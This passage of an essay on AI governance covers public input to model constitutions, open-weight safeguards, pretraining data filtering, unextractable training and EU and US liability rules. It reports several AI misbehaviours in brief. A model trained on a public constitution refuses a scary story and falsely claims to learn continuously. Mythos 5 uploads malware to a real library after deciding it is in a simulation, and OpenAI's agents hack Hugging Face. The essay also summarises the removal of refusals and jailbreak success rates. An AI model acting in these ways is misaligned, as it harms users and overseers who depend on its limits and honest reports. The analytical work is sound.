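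Allowing tailored political content is a good example of a popular rule that could do harm. Participants judged each prompt in isolation, and a single speech written for a particular kind of voter may look harmless. OpenAI's reviewers also had to consider what would happen if someone used the model to write millions of such speeches. This is a strong argument for letting someone overrule the public, but not necessarily for giving that power to the company selling the product.

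At present the companies have the final say. OpenAI stated that the public was less likely to change its highest-level rules, and it did not ask participants to check its final proposals. Anthropic added a principle on disability rights from the 2023 experiment to Claude's constitution in 2024, but it wrote the much longer constitution of January 2026 itself, with comments from more than a dozen outside reviewers. One of those reviewers, the law professor Jonathan Zittrain, noted at an event that Anthropic openly accepts that this is not a constitution "flowing from the governed" (Harvard Gazette, *One effort to safeguard humanity*, 2026).

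The companies present their exercises as early research rather than a transfer of power, and they have published the data so that others can criticise their choices. In March 2026 OpenAI still described collective alignment as one way it was investing in public feedback.

Others want the public to have real authority. Frazier (2026), in *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, proposes a council of 100 randomly selected Americans who would serve for two years after three months of training. They would choose three constitutions from candidates submitted by laboratories, researchers and the public, though a government agency would screen the candidates and could propose amendments. A company would have to train its models on one of the three to win federal contracts. The political theorist Hélène Landemore (2026) goes further in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, calling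 for a citizens' assembly, independent of laboratories and national governments, that could slow AI development.

### From a principle to an answer

Even if the public chooses principles by a perfectly fair vote, a model may apply them in ways the voters didn't expect. One principle in the public constitution was "Choose the response that is least scary." The voters may have been thinking of threats or disturbing behaviour. When someone asked for a very scary story about death, the model trained on the public constitution refused, while the model trained on Anthropic's constitution wrote one.

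Another principle favoured answers that show "learning from mistakes and improvement". When someone asked the public's model whether it could learn new things, it replied that it was continuously learning and getting smarter. The other model correctly explained that it did not learn from its conversations. The principle sounds like a call for humility, but it encouraged a misleading answer, even though honesty was a repeated requirement in the same constitution.

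Huang and colleagues had no direct way to measure how well a model followed each principle. They suggest showing participants examples of a model's behaviour so they can see what a principle might lead to. Participants in OpenAI's rankings do see examples, but they judge particular answers, and someone still has to work out the general rule behind their choices. Asking participants to approve that rule and then review the retrained model's answers would catch more misunderstandings, but it would take another round of work.

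Rules written by a company have the same weakness. Anthropic reported that its model Mythos 5 convinced itself that it was using a simulated internet and uploaded malware to a real public software library, arguably breaking one of the strictest rules in its constitution. Frazier still considers these constitutions very effective and Anthropic's recent models arguably its best behaved. Neerav Kingsland of the Anthropic Institute, the company's think tank, told the Harvard audience that Claude would not follow its constitution 100% of the time, and suggested a competition to find violations.

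## What happens to safeguards when anyone can change the model?

When Anthropic finds that Claude breaks a rule in its constitution, it can retrain the model and give every customer the new version. A company that publishes a model's weights gives up that control, because users decide which version to run and can train the model further until it no longer follows the rules.

### Safeguards with and without a host

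Most people use a large model through a host, a company that runs the model on its own machines and takes requests over the internet. In autumn 2026 Anthropic disclosed that people had used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. According to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, Anthropic banned and reported the accounts, then used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards. Keeping the weights closed had not prevented the misuse, but Anthropic could see it and respond.

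The developer of an open-weight model can offer a hosted version with the same protections, but nobody has to use it.

| Safeguard | Where it works | What changes once the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring and filters | On the host's machines | They cover only people who use that host |
| Account bans | On the host's machines | A banned user can run a private copy |
| Repairs | On the host's machines | They reach only people who choose to install them |
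| Withdrawal | On the host's machines | Other copies keep working |
| Training to refuse harmful requests | In the weights | Further training can weaken it |
| Gaps in the model's knowledge | In the weights | Someone has to teach the model what it lacks |

Refusals are the weakest of the safeguards that remain. Anyone with the weights can alter them so that the model refuses less but keeps most of its abilities. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, reports that Anthropic's researchers did this to Z.ai's open-weight model GLM-5.3. Few people need to do this themselves. CBS News found more than 8,000 models under a common label for versions without refusals on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models.

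Nobody can take back a model once its weights are published. In 2022 Hugging Face disabled GPT-4chan, a model trained on an offensive message board, but people can still find its weights elsewhere. Restricting access doesn't always stop weights from spreading. Meta approved users of its first LLaMA model case by case in 2023, but the weights leaked.

Developers have good reason to test a model before releasing its weights, because they can't take the weights back afterward. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards. After the release, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past those safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts, as they describe in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*. The same attacks failed against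 Claude. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but others can repeat the test because the weights are public.

### When one release is enough

Suppose 20 groups can each build the same model, and publishing it would do more harm than good. Each group studies the question separately and has a 5% chance of wrongly judging a release safe. The chance that at least one of them publishes is

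1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this problem the unilateralist's curse. A majority vote among these groups would almost never make the wrong choice, but without a vote the most optimistic group decides for everyone. To bring the overall risk back down to 5%, each group would have to cut its own chance of error to about 0.26%.

The 64% figure assumes that the groups make their mistakes independently. If they all rely on the same flawed safety test, they are right or wrong together, and the overall risk stays at 5%. If half of each group's risk comes from a shared test and half from its own judgement, the overall risk is about 42%. Shared errors make a crowd's vote less reliable, but here they reduce the chance that at least one group makes the mistake. Commercial pressure, by contrast, can make every group more careless. If each group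 has a 10% chance of error and the errors are independent, the overall risk is 88%.

Groups can also learn from each other. A group that knows 19 others have examined the same model and withheld it has good reason to doubt its own optimism. And the curse matters only if publishing is harmful. If publishing is beneficial, and each group independently has a 30% chance of wrongly withholding the model, the chance that all 20 withhold it is practically zero, so having many independent developers is an advantage.

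### The case for publishing weights

Researchers need a model's weights to study how it works internally. They also need a copy that stays the same, because a company can change a hosted model before anyone repeats the experiment. The UK AI Security Institute says in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that some of its own safety research needs access to weights.

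Openness also protects users. A hospital can run an open-weight model on its own machines without sending patients' records to another company. No supplier can alter or discontinue the hospital's copy, for the same reason that no one can recall a dangerous model once it is released. Competition also lowers prices. AISI calculated that Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2, the open-weight predecessor of GLM-5.3, cost $6.12 on tasks that both models always solved.

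Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), the letter that Microsoft and other companies also signed, accepts that modified models are hard to trace but argues that defenders need tools as capable as the attackers'. It also warns that relying on a few closed models would create single points of failure. CBS News describes a case that supports this argument. After OpenAI's agents hacked into Hugging Face's servers, the safeguards on closed models blocked some of Hugging Face's investigation because they misclassified it as an attack. Hugging Face used open-weight models to help with the work instead.

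The most ambitious argument for openness is that it prevents a few people from holding too much power. In *Heading off a near-term AGI arms race*, an early discussion on the web forum LessWrong, one participant proposed an open-source project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. The participant argued that thieves would soon copy any secret program, and that a government or criminal gang with sole access to it would face no check on its power. If everyone had the program, they could deter each other. Another participant asked readers to imagine a program on a floppy disk that turns any laptop into a nuclear bomb. Giving everybody a copy would not make them safer, because the program is much more useful for attack than for defence.

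Other early debates were about what openness protects people from. Supporters pointed out that if an open project's owners abuse its users, the users can copy the project and run it their own way, as the developers of the office software LibreOffice did when they stopped trusting Oracle. Critics answered that this protects people from a bad supplier but not from somebody who uses the same software against them. They also worried that the group in the biggest hurry would launch a shared AGI before anyone had made it safe, another form of the unilateralist's curse.

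One critic thought that sharing would keep power balanced only under four conditions, and gave each a probability:

- AI never improves itself explosively (0.4).
- No bad organisation combines shared code with secret improvements (0.2).
- Competing AI systems stay in a stable balance (0.05).
- Nobody can make an AI more powerful by making its goals less stable (0.5).

Multiplying these gives 0.2%, though the numbers were guesses and the conditions may not be independent. The second condition looks especially doubtful now because closed laboratories build on published research while keeping many of their own improvements secret.

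Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) treats openness as several separate choices. He thought that sharing safety methods and goals was plausibly good, and that the short-term effects of openness in general were mostly beneficial. But sharing code and scientific results could tighten the race as advanced AI approached. A developer a year ahead can spend six months on safety and still finish first, while one two months ahead cannot. Hanson had recommended narrowing the gaps between competitors so that no single project would dominate. A closer race could plausibly make such domination less likely while also leaving less time for caution.

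In July 2026, when the US government was considering action against open models, the companies' letter urged it not to restrict them (Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026)). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, agreed that open weights widen access, strengthen competition and give customers more control. He opposed a ban, partly because it would stop American businesses, but not criminals, from using these models. But he doubted that wide access always helps defenders more than attackers, because a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while defending the population could take years. He wanted mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

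Both sides have commercial interests. Anthropic sells access to closed models, and Nvidia sells the chips people need to run open ones. Their disagreement about attack and defence is partly a question of fact, and the answer may differ between biology and computer security.

### Harm beyond what already exists

A dangerous answer from a model does little extra damage if the same information is in a library. Marginal risk is the harm that a release adds to what people could already do:

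marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it

The second term has to include search engines, textbooks, other open-weight models and closed models that people can trick. It should also account for what others are about to publish. If a rival will release an equally capable model in four months anyway, publishing now mainly gives people access four months earlier.

EleutherAI, a research group that began on the chat service Discord, applied a similar idea. It published particular models for stated reasons, avoided being the first to release a new capability, and kept some discoveries private. In 2021 its co-founder Connor Leahy supported releasing models like GPT-3. He argued that safety researchers needed the weights and that well-funded groups could build such models anyway.

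However, a rule that compares a new model with existing ones depends on how careful other developers are. Once one group publishes a dangerous model, every later model of the same strength adds little risk by comparison. Small increases also compound. If each of 20 releases raises the expected harm by 5% over the one before, the expected harm ends up 2.65 times as high. A developer should therefore also compare a new model with a fixed starting point.

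OpenAI estimated marginal risk before releasing gpt-oss, its open-weight model of August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained versions of the model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. For biology, they used reinforcement learning on tasks related to creating threats and let the model browse the web. For cybersecurity, they trained it on hacking exercises. Even these versions did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "High" risk level in both areas.

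The altered model might have slightly increased what open-weight models could do in biology. But OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that another open-weight model already scored at or near gpt-oss's level on most of the biology tests. Testing an altered model was much better than asking the published version harmful questions, because it accounted for what an attacker could do to the weights. The results still depended on the skill of OpenAI's own attackers, and they don't apply to the stronger models of 2026.

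### What the 2026 tests found

Newer biology tests show weak safeguards more clearly than added danger. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) asked the model sensitive biological questions. GLM-5.2 answered more of them, and in more detail, than the American models. But the test did not check whether the answers were accurate, so it can't show how much they would help someone make a weapon. The non-profit SaferAI also reported that GLM-5.2 refused none of the group's biology or hacking tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*.

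CAISI's results on hacking were more mixed. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests, but it did not refuse any of ten tasks that involved building an exploit, a program that takes advantage of a software flaw. The same task can be part of a crime or of legitimate security testing, and the purpose isn't always clear from the request.

In July 2026, British and American officials tested whether Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 could carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. The attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, and finished the attack in one of ten attempts. Its safeguards did not stop it from trying. The network had no active defenders, and its designers had built in a route for the attacker,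 so the result does not show that Kimi could break into a well-protected company.

GLM-5.3 narrowed the gap soon afterwards. In Anthropic's tests on flaws in the Chrome browser's code, it built working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted in April because of its hacking ability, succeeded in 56, a difference small enough to be chance.

*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes a more realistic test of GLM-5.3. Mozilla publishes fixes to Firefox's code before all users receive the update. With about $1,000 of computing, the model used these fixes to develop attacks on six recent versions of Firefox. Once a victim loaded a web page, an attacker could read files on the victim's computer. Skilled people could already exploit this delay, so the added risk comes from making such attacks cheaper,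 faster and available to people with less skill.

It is much harder to tell how much damage open-weight models have done. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who defends open models, had argued that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos's weights had leaked in April. More than a month after GLM-5.3's release, he saw little public evidence of change. A wave of serious vulnerability disclosures followed in October. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stood by his view, though nervously, and conceded that "fine" might understate the disruption. He also noted that finding a flaw is only one step in an attack. A rise in disclosures doesn't measure damage, because it includes flaws that defenders found and repaired.

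The restricted release of Mythos offers a compromise. Fasano and colleagues report that selected defenders used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities before attackers had a comparable model. Open-weight models are only a few months behind in cybersecurity, so restricted release helps only if maintainers such as curl's can fix the flaws in that time.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Training a model to refuse leaves the dangerous knowledge in its weights. A developer can instead remove the relevant documents before pretraining. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested this by filtering out biology text that could help someone make a weapon. The filtered models did as well as unfiltered ones on general tests. They did poorly on questions about the missing subject, even after further training to restore that knowledge, which ran for 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens.

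This is good evidence that filtering lasts longer than refusal training, but an attacker with enough computing power might still undo it. Training a model with 7 billion parameters on 300 million tokens takes about 1.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, at six operations per parameter per token. That is one two-thousandth of the computing used for Pluralis-8B. A determined group could do far more training than that, though it would also need good material on the missing subject. *Deep Ignorance* also found that a filtered model can still use dangerous information supplied in its prompt or retrieved with a search tool.

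Filtering training data suits biology better than hacking. A general assistant can work without detailed knowledge of dangerous viruses, but a coding assistant has to understand software flaws to repair them. Filtering has to happen before training, so it can't fix a published model. A volunteer network could use it if the organisers prepared the data, as Covenant's did. In a fully open project, anyone could read the data recipe and see what was missing, but they would still have to train the model on it.

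Developers already filter training data for specialised biology models. Evo 2 learns from DNA sequences, and its developers left out the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites work in which further training on those genomes improved some of Evo 2's potentially dangerous abilities. Nobody knows how well an unfiltered Evo 2 would have done, so that experiment can't show how much of the filtering's protection remained.

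The same paper describes an alternative for researchers who need the knowledge. During training, the developer confines it to a small group of weights, then deletes those weights from the public version. Only trusted scientists can use the complete model. This avoids training two models, but somebody has to decide whom to trust and keep the complete version secure.

### A model that no participant can extract

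Volunteers could also train a model together without any of them obtaining all its weights. If the model is split into stages, as Pluralis-8B was, a participant could still collect every stage by repeatedly leaving and rejoining under new names. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to make the collected stages useless. The researchers, who work at Pluralis, want a network to be able to charge for its model and pay the people who trained it, which it can't do if any participant can take a free copy.

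Their method repeatedly changes neighbouring stages in ways that cancel out. Suppose the first stage multiplies its input by 6 and the second by 0.5, for a combined factor of 3. The network picks a random number, say 4, multiplies the first weight by it and divides the second by it. The weights become 24 and 0.125, whose product is still 3. Later it picks 5, and the weights become 120 and 0.025. Someone who combines the earlier first stage with the later second stage gets 24 × 0.025 = 0.6 instead of 3, so their copy gives wrong answers.

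Real stages use tables of weights instead of single numbers. If V is the last table in one stage and U is the first table in the next, the network picks a random table T that has an inverse and makes the changes

V → VT and U → T⁻¹U

T and T⁻¹ cancel when data passes through both stages. For a layer 2,048 numbers wide, T contains about 4.2 million numbers, which is far too many to guess. The machines delete T after using it.

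Long and colleagues applied 10,000 of these changes to two small language models with almost no effect on their predictions. Changing the weights every 30 seconds made one model run about 3% slower. Models assembled from mismatched stages did no better than untrained ones at first. Retraining them to a useful level took at least 60% of the computing needed to train a model from scratch, so a thief would save at most 40%.

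The protection depends on how much of the network an attacker controls. If the attacker has a share *p* of the machines, the network keeps *R* copies of each of *S* stages, and it changes the weights *T* times, the chance of collecting a matching set is roughly

(*T* − 2) × (3*pR*)^*S*

Suppose a network of 10,000 machines keeps ten copies of each of seven stages and uses the rest as reserves. An attacker with ten machines would have about a 1 in 46,000 chance of succeeding during a million changes, which would take nearly a year. By the same formula, an attacker with 100 machines would probably succeed within days. The method has run only in simulations on single machines, and it does not stop customers from training another model on the network's answers. Pluralis supplied machines for every stage of its own run, so a real network would have to protect the model from its organiser too.

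If the method works, it changes who can control the model:

| | Closed model | Open-weight model | Unextractable model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can inspect all the weights? | The company | Anyone | Nobody |
| Who can correct the model? | The company, for all customers | Each user, for their own copy | The participants, together |
| Who can stop it? | The company | Nobody | The participants, together |

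An unextractable model lacks one of the main safety benefits of open weights, because independent researchers can't examine it. It also has no host who can ban a dangerous user or withdraw the model. The participants could stop it by leaving, since it can't run without at least one copy of every stage, and an old backup of a missing stage would no longer fit the others. But no single participant could shut it down, and a court that seized one machine would get only a fragment of the model.

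Long and colleagues acknowledge that people could use such a network to run harmful services without fear of a takedown. They suggest that a varied group of participants monitor the model, enforce rules on its use and publish measurements of its behaviour. This might work if most participants want to prevent harm, but they would also earn money from the model and would lose that income if they switched it off.

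## Who is responsible for a model that no one owns?

When many people train a model together, each can truthfully say that others did most of the work. If the model causes harm, victims and regulators need to know who could have prevented it. They can start by looking inside the project, because even a very open one has people who admit participants, choose the data and pay the bills.

### Who runs an open project

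BigScience was an early attempt to share these decisions widely. In 2021 and 2022, the company Hugging Face coordinated more than 1,000 researchers, who built BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter language model, on a French public supercomputer. The table compares it with three more recent projects.

| Project | Who can take part | Who chooses the data | Who can stop a run | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
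| BigScience | Researchers who volunteer | Working groups | The organisers or the supercomputer's operator | Mainly the French state, through computing time |
| Marin | Anyone can propose an experiment, but reviewers decide | Core team | Core team | Open Athena and donors |
| Pluralis-8B | People whose machines Pluralis admits | Pluralis | Pluralis | Pluralis, and volunteers for their own machines |
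| Covenant-72B | Anyone with suitable servers | Covenant AI | Covenant AI or whoever can pause the blockchain | Token holders, through rewards |

Marin works much like a large open-source software project with paid staff. If something goes wrong, there are named people to question and an organisation that employs them. Contributors who dislike the staff's decisions can copy the code and start a rival project, which is the traditional check on open-source maintainers. But a rival would also have to pay for its own training run, so the threat to leave is much weaker than in ordinary software.

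BigScience relied more on written rules. Its members adopted an ethical charter of shared values such as openness, inclusivity and responsibility. The charter had only moral force and applied only to them, and they wrote a licence for everyone else. The licence lets people use and alter BLOOM for free but bans some uses, including giving medical advice and predicting whether someone will commit a crime. Anyone who passes the model on must include the same bans. A violation gives the licensor grounds to sue, but someone has to discover it first, and a temporary collaboration is badly placed to monitor how people use the model for years.

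### The dispute on Bittensor's Subnet 3

Token-based networks are meant to run without a central authority. Bittensor is a network of separate projects, called subnets, that pay their participants in tokens. Its blockchain continually issues a token called TAO, and TAO holders can stake their tokens to influence which subnets receive the new ones. According to Clark, participants trained Covenant-72B through Subnet 3.

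The Opentensor Foundation, which supports the network, argued in *The Bittensor Delegates Charter* that Bittensor "itself cannot have a charter" because it is only a mechanism for reaching agreement. The foundation wrote that if Bittensor has any preferences, they are openness and decentralisation, fixed immutably in its code. But a few people can change that code. According to Bittensor's *Governance*, three keys belonging to the foundation control upgrades, and token holders have no vote on them. Blockworks' *Bittensor Token Transparency Filing* says any two of the keys can pause or upgrade the blockchain. Foundation employees hold the keys, but the foundation has not published their names.

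On 9 April 2026, weeks after the release of Covenant-72B, Covenant AI's founder, Sam Dare, announced that the company was leaving Bittensor. The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026) reports that Dare accused Jacob Steeves, one of Bittensor's founders, of controlling the three key holders and changing the network whenever he chose. Dare also alleged that Steeves had punished Covenant in four ways:

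- cutting off new tokens to its subnets
- taking away its power to moderate its chat channels
- withdrawing its infrastructure
- selling tokens conspicuously during disputes

Steeves answered these four points the next day, according to The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026). He denied having any power to cut off tokens. He wrote that he had sold some of his holdings in Covenant's subnets because they were not running, and that this affected the subnets' income just as anyone else's sale would. He admitted that he had removed Dare's ability to delete posts, which Steeves considered honest criticism, but said he later restored that ability. He said he did not know what the claim about infrastructure meant, and he put his sales at less than 1% of what he had invested in Dare's teams.

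Steeves did not answer the broader charge that Bittensor's governance is a facade. The network's own documentation supports Dare on the formal rules, since three keys control upgrades and only the keyholders vote. It doesn't show that Steeves directs the keyholders. He stepped down as the foundation's chief executive in February 2026 but still works on the core software at a second foundation, which runs the computers that maintain the blockchain.

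His defence also suggests that, if ordinary sales reduce a subnet's income, a large investor can deprive a project of funds without the keys or any other special privileges. A volunteer who lent servers to Covenant could do little about control through either the keys or sales.

Covenant's departure hurt other people too. TAO fell from $338 to $285 within two hours, and users complained that Covenant had not warned its community. In Alliance News' *Astrid Intelligence positive despite Bittensor volatility* (2026), a London company said that a "prominent subnet operator", evidently Covenant, had sold a significant part of its holdings after announcing its exit.

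A subnet's owner also keeps the owner's key after leaving. TAO Daily's *Bittensor Community Presses Const on the Conviction Upgrade*, an article on a site for Bittensor enthusiasts, describes a departed owner who continued to collect 18% of a subnet's new tokens. Steeves proposed deciding ownership by the number of tokens people lock up multiplied by how long they lock them. This would discourage sudden exits but also let the wealthiest supporters outbid everyone else for control.

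Bittensor plans to add a second check on upgrades. Under its *Governance Plan*, two of the three key holders would first have to approve a proposal. Up to 32 voters, drawn from the leading subnet owners and the largest stakeholders, could then cancel it if at least 51% objected, or 17 voters if all 32 seats were filled. If they did nothing, it would take effect within two days. The plan was not in operation by mid-2026, and Steeves's target for full decentralisation is around December 2027.

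### Who the EU holds responsible

The European Union's AI Act places most duties for a general-purpose model, one that can do a wide range of tasks, on its provider. The European Commission's *General FAQ* defines the provider as whoever develops the model, or has it developed, and makes it available in the EU under their own name or trademark. Offering the model as a free download counts as making it available. When several organisations build a model together, the provider is typically the coordinator, according to *EU AI Act unpacked #27* (2025) by the law firm Freshfields. It can also be the consortium itself, depending on the facts and the contracts, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025). Putting a model on a website such as Hugging Face does not make the website its provider.

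Under the Commission's interpretation, Covenant AI would be the provider of Covenant-72B, and the people who lent it servers would not. But that interpretation is not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice could disagree. The rule also works less well for a group with no coordinator, contracts or registered name.

A provider must keep technical documentation for the authorities, inform companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers outside the EU must also appoint a representative there. Providers of free and open-source models can skip the documentation and the representative, but they still need the copyright policy and the data summary.

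This exemption applies only if anyone is free to use, alter and share the model without paying, and the weights, architecture and instructions for use are public. The licence may require credit but may not exclude commercial users. According to Slaughter and May's *What do the open source exemptions for GPAI models mean for you?*, a provider may also verify users for safety reasons if it does so fairly. Licences may include proportionate restrictions on high-risk uses, though BLOOM's ban on medical advice might be too broad. The unextractable models that Pluralis proposes would not qualify because their weights are secret, and charging for access would also disqualify them.

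Size matters as well. The Commission generally treats a model as general-purpose if its training used more than 10²³ FLOP and it can produce language, or images or video from text. Above 10²⁵ FLOP, the law presumes that a model poses systemic risk, meaning that its abilities could cause harm on a large scale. The provider then loses the open-source exemption. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, the projects compare as follows:

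| Model | Approximate training FLOP | Multiple of 10²³ | Share of 10²⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pluralis-8B | 2.6 × 10²² | 0.26 | 0.3% |
| BLOOM | 3.9 × 10²³ | 3.9 | 4% |
| Covenant-72B | 4.8 × 10²³ | 4.8 | 5% |
| Marin's largest model | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 25 | 25% |

Pluralis's slightly higher figure probably includes repeated calculations, which the Commission's guidelines leave out. By either figure, the model is below the lower threshold. That threshold is only a guide, so an unusually capable small model could still count as general-purpose. The Commission can also designate a model trained with fewer than 10²⁵ operations as a systemic risk, and the provider of a model above that level can argue that its model isn't one.

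Marin would need only four times as much computing to cross the upper threshold. It would then have to notify the Commission within two weeks, test the model adversarially, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. A company with a locked data centre can do all of this, but a permissionless network would struggle, especially to prevent theft. Each of Covenant's participants, for example, trained a complete copy of the model.

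A provider can show that it complies by following the EU's Code of Practice, which also covers who inside the organisation is responsible for risk. DG CNECT's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), from the Commission's digital policy department, describes four roles: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The provider must also give the people in these roles enough money, staff, information and computing power. A volunteer project could easily assign the titles, but it would have to get the resources from donors or token sales.

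### People who modify a model

Someone who trains an existing model further becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. Their duties then cover only the changes they made, unless the original posed a systemic risk. According to Mondaq's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General Purpose AI Models*, if nobody knows the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for a systemic-risk model and a third of 10²³ FLOP for any other.

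Suppose a volunteer network wants to train a 36-billion-parameter model further, as Nous Research planned to do. If the original developer used ten trillion tokens, the network could add about 3.3 trillion before it became a provider. If the original total is unknown and the model poses no systemic risk, the network could add only about 154 billion. A developer that publishes its training total therefore makes it much easier for others to build on its model without becoming providers.

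The amount of computing used to modify a model is a poor measure of how much the modification affects safety. The attempt to restore missing biology knowledge in *Deep Ignorance* used less than a two-thousandth of the lowest fixed limit, and removing refusals can take even less. A person who strips out a model's safeguards will therefore almost never become a provider under this rule, although other laws may apply to how they use the result.

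The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 and delayed many duties for high-risk systems, but National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the rules for general-purpose models stayed on schedule. Since 2 August the Commission has been able to investigate providers, order corrections and impose fines. Providers of models available before August 2025, such as BLOOM, have until August 2027 to comply. The computing threshold may also change. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) describes an internal note that lists reviewing it among the Commission's priorities for the year.

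### American rules

In the United States, state laws have so far concentrated on much larger models. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and its heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The law does not exempt developers who release open weights, but Covenant-72B would need about 200 times more training compute to reach the threshold, and Marin's largest model about 40 times more. A volunteer network with little revenue would avoid the heaviest duties however large its model.

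Soares (2026) reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that federal lawmakers have proposed requiring developers to be able to suspend or shut down their models in an emergency. Nobody can switch off weights that people have already downloaded, so this requirement, taken literally, would effectively ban publishing the weights of any model it covered. Lawmakers could limit the requirement to copies the developer runs, which would preserve open release, but the developer would still be unable to shut down copies that other people run.

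### Finding the computers

Thresholds based on computing power work only if developers report how much they use or regulators can find out. A frontier data centre is hard to hide because it needs so many chips and so much electricity. Epoch AI points out that many proposals for monitoring AI depend on frontier training staying in a few such centres, or in large sites with dedicated fibre links between them. If scattered computers could do the same work, a government might ban a training run but be unable to find it.

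Covenant's run used roughly 20 groups of eight chips over three months. Reaching 10²⁵ FLOP in the same time would take about 420 such groups, and somewhat more in practice because efficiency falls as more participants join. The individual sites could be so small that an inspector looking for giant buildings would miss all of them.

For now, this is easier to tolerate because of the gap in scale, which Epoch AI doubts will close this decade. A regulator that watches the big data centres would still see where companies are training the most capable models. A permissionless run is also hard to keep secret because it has to advertise for participants, though a network of approved members could be easier to hide.

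That is reassuring only if danger depends on how close a model is to the frontier. If a model becomes dangerous at a fixed level of ability, more efficient training brings that level within reach of smaller runs. If the computing needed for a given ability falls threefold each year, then in under three years a run the size of Covenant-72B could produce an ability that takes 10²⁵ FLOP today. Defenders would also have better models by then, but they might not be able to protect everyone in time.

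Governments could try to track smaller groups of chips. Epoch AI estimated in late 2025 that the world had AI chips equivalent to 15.7 million of Nvidia's H100s, with less than 2% at any one site. If they were all in groups of eight, a register would need nearly two million entries. Many of the groups would belong to universities and small companies, which would have to complete the same paperwork as laboratories that have legal departments to handle it.

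Other ways of finding the computers intrude more on privacy. Chips could report their location, but this would also reveal where their owners work. Cloud companies could check the identity and purpose of anyone who rents many chips, though a determined group could split its order between suppliers. Internet providers could look for the regular uploads of a training run, but they would have to monitor a lot of innocent traffic.

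Regulators could avoid much of this by focusing on release. They could require an organiser to test a model, wherever it was trained, and publish the results before posting its weights. Small developers would still have to pay for the tests, so whether they are required should depend on what a model can do as well as its size. The requirement would cover projects that want to publish under their own name, including all the volunteer runs so far, but not a group that trains a model in secret and keeps it.

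### Who should answer for harm?

Holding someone responsible for a problem makes most sense when they could have foreseen it and done something about it. In a collective project, that ability is spread across several people.

| Who | What they can do | Why they may be the wrong target |
|---|---|---|
| Organiser | Choose the data, test the model and delay its release | May disband or have no money |
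| Author of the training software | Build in security checks | Cannot control who uses public code |
| Contributor of computing | Leave the run | Usually can't tell what the model will do |
| Host | Remove the weights or ban users | Has no control over other copies |
| Deployer (whoever puts the model to use) | Test it for a particular job and switch it off | May be unable to detect faults from training |

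The case for making contributors liable is weak. Someone who held one of Pluralis-8B's seven stages could not have tested the whole model, and joint liability would drive away the people with the most to lose. The case is stronger against a participant who knowingly plants a backdoor. It is also weak against software authors, because the same training code can produce a harmless model or a dangerous one.

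It is much more reasonable to hold the organiser responsible for faults that testing before release could have caught. The deployer should answer for how it uses the model. A company that lets an untested chatbot advise customers on mixing cleaning chemicals can't reasonably blame the 70 people who lent their servers. Hosts have a more limited responsibility. They can act quickly once someone reports a problem, as Hugging Face did with GPT-4chan, but they can't inspect every upload in depth.

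European liability law takes a similar approach. From 9 December 2026, EU countries have to apply a new directive that treats software as a product, so people can claim compensation when a defect injures them. The directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A company that builds such software into its own product can still be liable for a defect in that software.

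These rules leave some cases without a useful defendant. A criminal who runs a modified copy at home is responsible for the crime, but may be impossible to find or unable to pay, and the organiser may have dissolved years earlier. PYMNTS's *Decentralization Emerges as a Test of Big Tech’s AI Power* reports a warning from a team at MIT that decentralised AI may create such accountability gaps and perverse incentives. Requiring organisers to carry insurance would help victims, but few volunteer projects could afford much of it.

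### The case for supporting alternatives

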